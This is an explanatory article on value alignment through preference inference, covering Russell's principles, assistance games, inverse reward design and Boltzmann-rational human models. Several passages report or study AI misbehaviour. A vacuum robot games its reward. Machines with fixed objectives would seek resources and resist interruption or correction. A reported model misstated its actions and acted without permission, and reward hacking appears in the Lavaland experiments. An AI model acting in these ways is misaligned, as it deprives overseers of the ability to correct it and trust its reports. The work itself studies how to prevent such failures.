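# Machines that are uncertain about human preferences: how value alignment by preference inference works

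## Why build a machine without a fixed goal

In value alignment by preference inference, engineers design an artificial intelligence to satisfy human preferences without giving it a fixed goal. The machine starts out not knowing these preferences, infers them from what people do and say, and never treats its conclusions as certain. The approach owes most to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who set it out for general readers in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Its central formal model is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same world for the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it.

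### The standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People supply an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives two instances. A problem-solving program receives a goal and a table of costs, and looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, a formula that scores what happens, and learns by trial and error to get the highest total score it can. Other fields follow much the same pattern. Control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected loss and economists maximise utility, and in each case someone outside the procedure has chosen the quantity to optimise.

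The idea is old. Aristotle held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given, and modern decision theory still counts an agent as rational if it chooses what it can expect to serve its objectives best. Russell (2022) accepts this definition for people, who are entitled to their own objectives, but *If We Succeed* calls the standard model "a mistake" because it applies the same definition to machines, whose objectives are only somebody's attempt to write down what they wanted.

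Such attempts tend to go wrong. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, and others have adopted the name. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an extract from Toby Walsh's book *God AI*, applies it to poorly thought-out prompts. The textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig gives a more everyday example. A designer wants a robot vacuum cleaner to keep the floor clean, and rewards it for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, over and over.

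The vacuum cleaner shows why a better machine can make matters worse. Suppose the floor holds twenty bits of dirt and the robot earns a point for each one it sucks up. A crude robot that can only drive and suck earns at most twenty points and leaves a clean floor. A cleverer robot that discovers how to empty its own bag can dump the dirt and collect it again, so its score has no limit and the floor never stays clean. Both robots have the same flawed objective, but the first was too limited to exploit the flaw.

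Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the danger decades earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also retold "The Monkey's Paw", the story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener warned that we had better be certain "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". People often quote this line without mentioning that he was writing about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene in time. A wrong purpose does limited damage while someone can notice it and stop the machine.

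Russell adds that the machine may become harder to stop. A sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will take steps in advance to make sure it achieves that objective, such as acquiring money or computing power and defending itself against interference. It will do this even if nobody programs in a goal of surviving, because an interruption would leave the objective unmet.

The argument assumes that people can hardly ever write down a complete and correct objective for a machine operating in the world. No theorem supports this assumption, and it is false for chess, where the standard model works very well. Midas and the vacuum cleaner only illustrate the assumption, and Russell's favourite real case, the social media feed, is less settled than he sometimes makes it sound. He argues that algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to change users into people whose clicks are easier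 to predict, but he says only that this "may be contributing" to polarisation. Driving is a more ordinary example and, judging from everyday experience, I think it gives stronger support.

According to Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford roboticist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), people say they want a self-driving car to avoid collisions. A car with only that goal drives too slowly, brakes until its passengers feel sick, and stops in the street in front of a blowing plastic bag.

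### Three principles

In *Human Compatible*, Russell replaces the standard model with three principles. The first reads: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." "Preferences" here means how a person would rank whole futures, including gambles between them. The principle rules out goals of the machine's own, such as staying switched on, except where they serve what people want. It also rules out building in the designer's private idea of the good. In *Human-Compatible AI*, an exchange published by Noema, Russell denied that he was proposing to install one idealised value system, and called the plurality of human beliefs "far from impossible to handle".

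Russell's second principle is that "the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." The machine therefore must not treat any stated objective as the complete truth. This is where the new model departs from the standard one, which Russell regards as the extreme special case where people can specify everything that matters. The uncertainty is also the hoped-for source of safety, because a machine that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off.

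The third principle is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." Behaviour therefore takes precedence over both the designer's specification and any theory of the good that the machine might work out without consulting people. Russell defines "behaviour" broadly, to include inaction, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures as well as choices. Commands are also evidence. In the standard model, "fetch me a coffee" becomes the objective, whereas under the third principle it is strong evidence that the speaker would like a coffee, but very weak evidence that they would like one regardless of the consequences.

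### The vocabulary, in one kitchen

In an essay for the online forum Edge, Russell described a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. A version of his example with invented numbers is enough to define the terms needed for the theory. In this version, the robot has to serve its owner one hot drink.

A Markov decision process is the standard way to describe a problem of acting over time. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it formally in their survey of inverse reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, here an empty cup, a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and a set of actions, here brewing coffee and brewing tea. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another. The kettle always works, but the coffee machine jams one morning in ten and leaves the cup empty until the next day. The reward function gives 10 for the drink the owner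 likes and −6 for the other. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so with γ = 0.9 a drink tomorrow is worth nine tenths of a drink today. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the total reward it can expect to collect, after discounting:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

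Solving a Markov decision process means finding the policy with the highest value. Suppose the owner likes coffee and the robot tries the coffee machine every morning until it works. Nine times in ten the robot gets a reward of 10 immediately, and otherwise it faces the same problem a day later. The value of this policy is therefore V = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.9 × V, or about 9.9, while brewing tea is worth −6.

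All this assumes that the robot has the reward function. Suppose instead that the owner likes either coffee or tea and the robot has no record of which. This hidden preference is the reward parameter, θ. The robot now faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Its current view of the kitchen is not enough to act on, so it has to carry forward what it has learned. Russell suggests in *Uncertain Learning Agents* that partial observability is perhaps the main reason intelligent agents need memory.

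What the robot carries forward is its belief, a probability for each possible θ. The belief it starts with is the prior, say one half for coffee and one half for tea. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior when evidence comes in:

P(θ | evidence) = P(evidence | θ) × P(θ) / P(evidence)

One morning the owner gets up first and makes coffee. The robot has a human model, an assumption about how people with each preference behave. In this model, coffee lovers make coffee on 80% of mornings and tea lovers on 20%. The probability that the owner is a coffee lover therefore rises from 0.5 to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. A second morning of coffee raises it to about 0.94, and more such mornings bring it closer to 1 without reaching it. A different human model would have given a different probability from the same two mornings.

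Uncertainty alone does not change what the robot should do. If we ignore the jams, coffee and tea each have an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 under the prior. If no more evidence could ever arrive, the robot might as well have a fixed objective that gives either drink a score of 2, as in the standard model. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* accepts this, but adds that the averaging is invalid when more evidence may arrive, as it may here. After watching for one morning, the robot will have a belief of 0.8 in one drink or the other, and serving that drink has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−6) = 6.8. The day's delay reduces this to 6.12, which is still about three times the value of guessing at once. A robot with the averaged objective would have no reason to watch. Russell therefore considers the main difference between the two models to be the flow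 of information about preferences from people to the machine while it runs.

### From watching people to working with them

Inference is the oldest part of the approach. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell (1998) posed the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the classic definition of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as "the problem of extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". IRL reverses reinforcement learning, which derives behaviour from a reward function.

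According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell intended inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for two uses, modeling how humans and animals learn and obtaining a reward function for building an agent that performs well at some task. An engineer with the second aim could instead train the machine to copy an expert directly, but copied behavior transfers poorly to new situations. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a copying system learns to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas IRL looks for the features of the expert's driving that explain the turn, which may also apply on other streets.

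Ng and Russell recognised from the start that, under this definition, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because all actions are equally good to someone who is indifferent to every outcome. To address this, Ng and Russell picked a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir instead computed a probability distribution over the possible reward functions, like the kitchen robot's belief over θ.

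In IRL by itself, the observer only observes. Also in 2007, Alan Fern and colleagues described a hidden-goal model in which the observer acts as an assistant. The assistant watches a person pursue a goal it cannot see, treats that goal as the hidden part of a POMDP, and chooses actions that save the person effort. The model takes the person's way of acting as given, so the person does nothing special to help the assistant infer the goal.

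Russell reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He told Quanta Magazine that in 2014 he decided the purpose of AI was in some sense the overall quality of human experience. That left the question of how a machine could know what improves it. A few months later, while talking with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he saw that a machine uncertain about human preferences could use a kind of IRL to learn more. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the original version of the assistance game, in which the person may act to teach the machine. Russell's book *Human Compatible* followed in 2019.

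Russell began using the language of "alignment" in the same period. In a 2014 comment reproduced by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), he warned that a machine's utility function "may not be perfectly aligned" with human values. In his essay for Edge, he went further and called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values".

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити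 ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports that he regrets having introduced the term "alignment". People take it to mean that the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which Russell considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that engineers can finish alignment once and then leave the machine to run by itself. Both remarks are consistent with his 2019 principles, which were written for a machine that does not know exactly what people want.

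## Human values as a hidden variable

The kitchen robot had only two hypotheses about its owner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) generalizes this to a set Θ of possible reward parameters. A reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) scores each combination of a state of the world s, an action a_H by the person and an action a_R by the robot, and the score depends on the true θ. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a prior distribution over Θ. Only the person sees which θ was drawn, but both the person and the robot know the prior.

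The random draw of θ, a person's values, represents what a machine should consider likely before it has met that person. It doesn't describe how people acquire their values. θ can be a label such as "coffee", a single number, or a long list of weights for how much the person cares about each feature of the world.

The machine's objective is always to choose the policy with the highest expected total of R under the true θ, whatever that is. Evidence changes only the probabilities the machine uses to estimate this total.

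In a simpler design, the robot would infer the person's reward function and adopt it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that a robot can learn from people's morning routines that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that a robot that adopted the reward function behind someone's morning routine would wash its own face and then try to drink the coffee. It should instead have the coffee ready by the time the person has finished washing.

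He calls this fix a minor tweak, but it also affects how the machine should treat new evidence. Suppose the owner prefers tea and has been making coffee all week for a guest. A robot that has adopted coffee as its goal will make less coffee once somebody corrects it, so the correction is a loss by the robot's own goal. A robot whose objective is to satisfy the owner's preferences can expect to do better once it learns what they are.

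### When uncertainty makes no difference

The kitchen robot's uncertainty mattered only because it could still learn something. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general result: a machine with no more evidence to come should follow the best policy for the average reward function. For a policy π, let d(s) be the number of times the machine can expect to visit state s, with later visits discounted. If rewards depend only on the state, the value of the policy is the sum of d(s) × R(s; θ) over all states. Averaging over the machine's belief gives:

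E[V(π; θ)] = E[Σ d(s) R(s; θ)]

= Σ d(s) E[R(s; θ)]

The second line is the value of the same policy under the average reward function, so any policy that maximises the first expression also maximises the second.

The proof takes d(s) outside the expectation, which is valid only if the machine's movements do not depend on θ. This condition holds if the machine never observes anything that depends on θ. Once a person can make a choice, complain or answer a question, the machine can move differently for different values of θ. Then d(s) varies with θ and the second line no longer follows.

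Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the result with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. The person values p paperclips and s staples at θp + (1 − θ)s, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below ⅓, one of each if θ is between ⅓ and ⅔, and two paperclips if θ is higher.

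If the robot sees two staples, θ could be anything from 0 to ⅓, with an average of ⅙. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × ⅚ = 75 on average, against 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for the paperclips. A robot that was certain θ was exactly ⅙ would make the same choice. (Averaging θ itself works here because the reward is linear in θ. In general the machine has to average the rewards.)

A machine that acts on an average can still be careful if the average includes some very bad possibilities. Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, apply this to software that labels photographs. Engineers usually train such software as if every mistake were equally harmful, and one program labelled a person as a gorilla. Russell proposes a prior over how harmful different mistakes are. If some mistakes may be extremely harmful, their average harm is high, and the software does better to answer "don't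 know" than to risk one.

A machine that expects to learn more about the true reward function has a reason to keep its options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats a machine that has a fixed chance p of learning that function at each step. Until it does, its best policy maximises a mixture of the average reward and a quantity called POWER, which measures how well the machine could do on average if it knew which reward function was the true one. The higher p is, the more weight POWER has in the mixture. For example, if a kitchen robot doesn't know which of two hot drinks its owner wants, and the owner will be awake in a minute, it should boil water, which both drinks need, before it opens the last packet of either.

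### What an instruction tells the machine

Under the third principle, a machine treats a request for coffee as evidence rather than as an objective. Russell explains in his slides that, other things being equal, the request means coffee is probably worth more than the machine would otherwise have expected.

Bayes' rule makes "other things being equal" precise. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to the owner loving coffee and loving tea. Coffee lovers ask for coffee on 60% of mornings, while tea lovers ask for it only when they have guests, on 3% of mornings. The request raises the probability that the owner loves coffee from 0.5 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.03), or about 0.95.

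Now suppose the shortest way to the café runs through a neighbour's flowerbed, and the robot does not know how much its owner cares about flowers. If the robot's prior treats caring about flowers as unrelated to wanting coffee, the request for coffee does not change its belief about how much the owner cares about flowers. If the short cut saves time worth 1 to the owner, and the robot's average estimate of the damage is 5, it should walk round, whereas a robot whose only objective was to get coffee would walk through the flowerbed.

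The robot could damage countless things on the way to the café, but Russell argues that it does not need to find out what they are all worth as long as it leaves them alone. Every plan that spares the flowerbed gets the same score for flowers, so the robot can compare these plans without knowing what the flowers are worth.

He adds that leaving things alone is usually good in itself, because the world is roughly the result of people acting on their preferences. Somebody planted the flowers and waters them. The state of the world is therefore evidence of what people want, though weaker evidence than a request. A pile of dirty dishes also results from people's actions, and few owners would want a robot to preserve it.

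### A written reward as a clue

A reward function is a more exact way to instruct a machine, but *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even this as evidence about what the engineer wanted. In its example, a robot must reach a pot of gold. Its designer, Alice, expects it to meet dirt paths and grass. She writes a reward function that favours reaching the gold quickly and keeping off the grass, and tests it on maps with those kinds of ground. Later the robot comes to a field of lava. Alice never considered lava, so any score her function gives it is accidental.

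The method rests on one assumption about designers: they are likely to write a given reward function to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by their true standards, in the situations they designed it for. Let w be the weights that Alice really places on features such as grass and lava, and w̃ the weights she wrote down. A robot that follows w̃ on the training maps will meet each feature a certain number of times on average. Call this list of averages φ̃. The probability of writing w̃ is then

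P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where w·φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces. The designer is Boltzmann-rational: better reward functions are exponentially more likely, and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably the designer finds them. At β = 0 the choice is random. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the designer might have written, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

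P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) × P(w)

In an invented example, Alice is equally likely to mind or not mind her robot crossing grass. On the training map, the robot can take a dirt path or a short cut over grass. If she minds, the path is worth 3 to her and the short cut 1. If she does not, the path is worth 2 and the short cut 3. With β = 1, she would write a reward function that sends the robot along the path with probability 0.88 if she minds and 0.27 if she does not. If she writes such a function, the probability that she minds rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

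The same calculation leaves the robot's belief about lava at its prior, even if Alice's reward function gives lava a definite score. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every reward function Alice could have written, and the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w).

Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires the robot to work out how it would behave under another reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first adds up the terms for only a random sample of reward functions. The second works out how the robot would behave on the training map under w̃, treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

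"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The measure was the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava. In one version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable score for it. Another version modelled reward hacking, where a machine exploits a measurement that no longer matches what it was supposed to measure. In that version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other.

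In two harder versions, the robot had no lava detector. It received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The simulated designer scored the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. It turned these scores into a reward function either by fitting a formula to 1,000 examples or by training a classifier to distinguish only those three kinds of terrain.

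The robot that treated the written reward as evidence touched lava less often than the one that took it literally, in the two simple versions and with the fitted formula. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which could label a lava square as the target before the robot began reasoning about rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report these results in a bar chart without percentages.

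The experiment shows that the inference works if designers err in the way the formula assumes, but it doesn't test whether they do, because no person designed any of the rewards. In the two simple versions, the program picked them at random. The formula also treats errors as independent, whereas a real designer may make the same mistake every time.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested their method with real users, in a grid world and on a robot arm. Users could write a separate reward function for each environment, and the method treated these functions as evidence about one true reward. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that this can make the job easier, since the designer has to think about only one environment at a time.

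AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised a different worry. He finds a text editor that does exactly what he types easier to predict than a search engine that guesses what he meant, and predictability seems valuable in a powerful system. Hadfield-Menell answered that in complicated settings "predictable" often means predictably bad. That is a fair reply in the lava example, but Alice still loses the ability to tell what her robot will do just by reading the function she wrote.

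### Why the caution has to be added

The robot can account for its ignorance about lava and still walk into it. Suppose the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, the detour takes eight steps, and each step subtracts 1 from the score. The robot considers lava equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. These values average to zero, so the direct route scores −4 on average and the detour −8. By the average-reward result, the robot should take the direct route.

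Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and replace the average with the worst case. The robot draws a sample of possible weights from its posterior and picks the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. The direct route could score as low as −14, so the robot takes the detour. A later method, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), also computes a distribution over rewards first and then adds caution.

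Worst-case planning requires a further choice from the designer. Adding the same constant to every route's score doesn't change which route is best, so the posterior cannot determine that constant. The constant doesn't affect planning by average score, because it shifts all the routes equally. But if one hypothesis in the sample scores every route 100 points lower than the others do, it will always be the worst case, and the robot will ignore the rest. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt failed completely and that he took a long time to find out why.

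The remedy is to choose a reference point that gets the same score under every hypothesis. If the reference point is the starting position, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If it is the robot's typical behaviour in training, the robot tries to reproduce that behaviour. The second option worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps looked much like the training maps. In either case, a person has chosen the fallback. Hadfield-Menell said that if you want different behaviour under uncertainty, "you have to say what to do in that case".

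The caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell defends the caution as a rough way to express designers' belief, missing from the prior, that surprises are more often disastrous than wonderful. Designers could include this belief in the prior directly. If lava had equal chances of being worth +10 and −40, its average would be −15, and a robot that planned by averages would take the detour without any special rule.

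### Where the prior comes from

The prior strongly affects the result, so it matters who chooses it and why. Ramachandran and Amir suggest fitting it to the problem, with a uniform prior when nothing is known about the rewards, one concentrated near zero if most states probably do not matter, and one with peaks at both extremes if a few states are goals and the rest are not. For adventure games, they use a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards, because picking up the treasure is just as rewarding whether or not a door is locked.

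These are reasonable guesses about small problems. Hadfield-Menell suggested on AXRP that a company whose product has many users could fit the prior to data. To study worst cases, he said he would make the set of possible preferences as broad as he could. He also mentioned work by Rohin Shah that derives prior information from the assumption that people had arranged the world to their liking before the machine was switched on. He said that current analyses of assistance games lack a rigorous account of priors, and that developing one could take a couple of PhD theses or more.

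In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards instead of writing a prior. With enough data, the network's estimates approach the best possible from the behaviour. The training tasks serve as the prior, and the guarantee holds only if later people and tasks come from the same distribution as those in training.

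Evidence can often correct a poor prior. Suppose the kitchen robot had started with a probability of only 0.1 that its owner loved coffee. Each morning of coffee multiplies the odds by four, so after four mornings the probability is about 0.97. But a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays there, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. Suppose the owner likes coffee in the morning and hates it at night, but the robot's only hypotheses are "loves coffee" and "loves tea". After a month of mornings, the robot will be almost certain that its owner loves coffee and will serve it at midnight, and further mornings will only make it more certain.

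In this example the set lacks a feature, the time of day. Hadfield-Menell thinks many failures of real systems have this form. A social media company, for instance, measures how much people use its site but not how much they regret using it. His doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), shows that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can keep making mistakes however long it learns. Such a robot may also refuse correction, because its model excludes the explanation that would justify the correction.

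The machine can consider a larger set of possible true rewards than the set the designer chooses from. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer may choose from a short list of simple functions while the machine considers many others that are more complicated. But somebody still has to describe the larger set, and Schwarzer and colleagues doubt that human reward functions in complex environments have any known form.

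If the set includes every possible reward function, the machine can't learn anything from people unless it assumes something about how their preferences lead to their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that without such an assumption, any reward function is compatible with anything people do. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is then some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

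## Inferring preferences from what people do

Most methods for learning rewards from behaviour assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. The kitchen robot's human model assigned a percentage to each action under each θ, and the robot used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ. The Boltzmann-rational model instead calculates these percentages from the rewards. Inverse reward design applies this model to designers.

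### The Boltzmann-rational model

Suppose a person chooses an option a from a set of options. In the form used by Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the probability of that choice is

P(a | θ) = exp(β r(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β r(a′; θ))

where r(a; θ) is the reward that a brings if θ is true, and the sum runs over all the options. As before, β = 0 means a random choice, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. When an action has later consequences, r stands for the total value of taking that action and acting well afterwards.

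When a person chooses between two options, the odds of picking the better one are exp(β × the difference in their rewards), so mistakes become rarer as the difference grows. With β = 1, the person picks the worse option 27% of the time if the difference is 1, but only 0.7% of the time if it is 5.

Economists and psychologists used this formula long before roboticists did. Jeon and colleagues derive it for someone who settles for a good enough choice. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average. Many probability distributions over the options would produce that shortfall. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of these, so it assumes the least beyond what we know. A larger shortfall gives a lower β. This derivation makes the formula a sensible default when we know nothing else about a person's errors. It is a weaker justification for real people,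 because psychologists have documented many of their errors in detail.

Suppose a person values either tea or coffee one unit more than the other, and the machine considers the two possibilities equally likely. A tea lover picks tea with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), and a coffee lover picks it with probability 1 / (e^β + 1). Each choice of tea therefore multiplies by e^β the odds that the person prefers tea. With β = 1, one choice raises the probability from 50% to 73%, and three raise it to 95%. With β = 5, a single choice raises it to 99%.

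But the person may have been half asleep and taken the nearest cup. In that case, the choice carries no information about which drink they prefer, and the probability should have stayed at 50%. The machine with β = 5 has instead raised it to 99%.

A lower β only delays the problem. If the tea is nearest every morning, the machine with β = 1 also passes 99% on the fifth morning. Random errors do less harm than repeated ones because they tend to cancel out. If the cups change places at random, each choice of tea multiplies the odds by e^β and each choice of coffee divides them by the same factor.

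### Comparisons, pushes, sentences and carpets

People reveal their preferences in many ways besides choosing drinks. Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to most of them by asking what else the person could have done and how each option would have affected the robot's behaviour. A shove or a sentence has no reward of its own, so the formula uses the reward of the motion it leads to.

| Evidence | What the person could have chosen | What the machine scores |
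|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two motions | Each motion |
| Demonstration | Any motion the person could have shown | Each motion |
| Correction by hand | Any push on the robot's arm | The planned motion, bent smoothly to fit each push |
| Instruction | Any sentence the robot understands | The average over all motions that fit each sentence |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | Freezing on the spot, or finishing the plan |
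| State of a room | Any state the room could be in | The average over past human actions that could have produced each state |

For example, suppose a person tells a robot on a riverbank, "do not go into the water". The robot could obey by standing still or by crossing the bridge. If the person wants it to cross, crossing is worth 2 and standing still is worth 0. If the person wants it to stay, these values are reversed. The person could also have said "stay where you are", which scores 0 if they want the robot to cross and 2 if they want it to stay. The sentence about water allows both actions, so it scores an average of 1 in either case. With β = 1, someone who wants the robot to cross would mention the water with probability 73%, and someone who wants it to stay would do so with probability 27%. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, the robot should now be 73% sure that the person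 wants it to cross.

The state of a room similarly gives evidence of people's preferences. If a carpet lies between the door and the kitchen and has no footprints on it, people have probably been walking round it, and a robot that arrives later can infer that it should do the same. Inverse reward design also fits the scheme, where the options are the reward functions that the designer might have written.

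Praise and blame need more careful interpretation because, in experiments, people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat a punishment as a preference for the motion the person expected over the one they saw.

The machine combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities given the person's preferences, θ. This is valid only if the pieces are independent once θ is known, which is not true of ten demonstrations of the same bad habit. The kind of evidence a person chooses to give can also be informative. For example, a person who hits the off switch has decided that gently pushing the machine would not be enough.

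The scheme depends on the machine knowing which options the person had. If there was no coffee in the house, both kinds of person would have taken tea with probability 1, so the choice carries no information. A machine that wrongly assumes there was coffee still updates to 73%. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for every kind of evidence that requires the machine to guess the options.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

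Even a machine with a correct model of the human and unlimited data can't always identify the reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which reward functions a machine cannot tell apart.

One kind of ambiguity arises when outcomes depend on chance, because different reward functions can give an action the same average value. Suppose the kitchen robot's owner gets 10 from coffee, 7 from tea and 0 from an empty cup, and the coffee machine jams one morning in ten, leaving the cup empty. Pressing its button is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. An owner who gets 8 from coffee, 7 from tea and 18 from a jam would behave in the same way, because 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18 is also 9. In this kitchen, it makes no difference which owner the robot is serving. It does matter if the robot moves to a kitchen where the machine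 jams nine mornings in ten. If the robot has inferred the first reward function, the button is now worth 1, so it makes tea. If it has inferred the second, the button is worth 17, so it presses it.

The other kind of ambiguity comes from rewards and penalties that cancel out over time. A bonus for entering a state, followed by a suitably discounted penalty for leaving it, changes no decision. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational person, there are no other kinds of ambiguity. Neither kind does any harm while the machine stays in the environment where it learned. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly, some reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly may be as wrong as possible in the new environment.

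Mistakes can make preferences easier to infer. If β is 1 and a person takes tea 73% of the time, tea must be worth one unit more to them than the alternative. If the person never errs and always takes tea, the difference could be any positive amount. Perfect choices therefore reveal the best option, but usually not the ranking of the others. For this reason, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves out experts who never act at random.

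More varied evidence also helps. A morning with the worn-out coffee machine would show whether the owner likes jams. Skalse and Abate cite work by Haoyang Cao and colleagues showing that several environments together can reduce the ambiguity. A prior that the owner is very unlikely to love jams would also protect the robot, but its data from the first kitchen could never confirm that prior.

### Preferences or mistakes?

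In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe a deeper ambiguity that observing a person in more environments does not remove. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and limitations. The machine sees only the behaviour, and many different pairs of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour.

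A person who always drinks tea may like tea and be good at getting what she likes. She may like coffee and be so bad at getting it that she always ends up with tea. She may have no preferences at all, only habits. Or she may care only about doing, at each moment, exactly what she does. These explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so we can't tell which is right by watching her for longer.

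Scientists often choose between such explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and argue as follows:

1. Any planner and reward function that explain the behaviour also generate it, so a program for them needs only a short addition to become a program for the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than the behaviour's own shortest program.
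2. The explanations in which she has only habits, or wants exactly what she does, need little more than that program. The habits explanation, for example, adds a reward of zero for everything. These strange explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. The person who is good at getting tea and the person who is hopeless at getting coffee have explanations of similar length.
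4. The explanation we would accept is longer than the strange ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good explanation has to include facts like these.

The last step is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, between people and even within one person, and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. But their negative conclusion does not depend on it. If the sensible explanation were as short as the strange ones, a machine choosing by simplicity still could not tell which was right.

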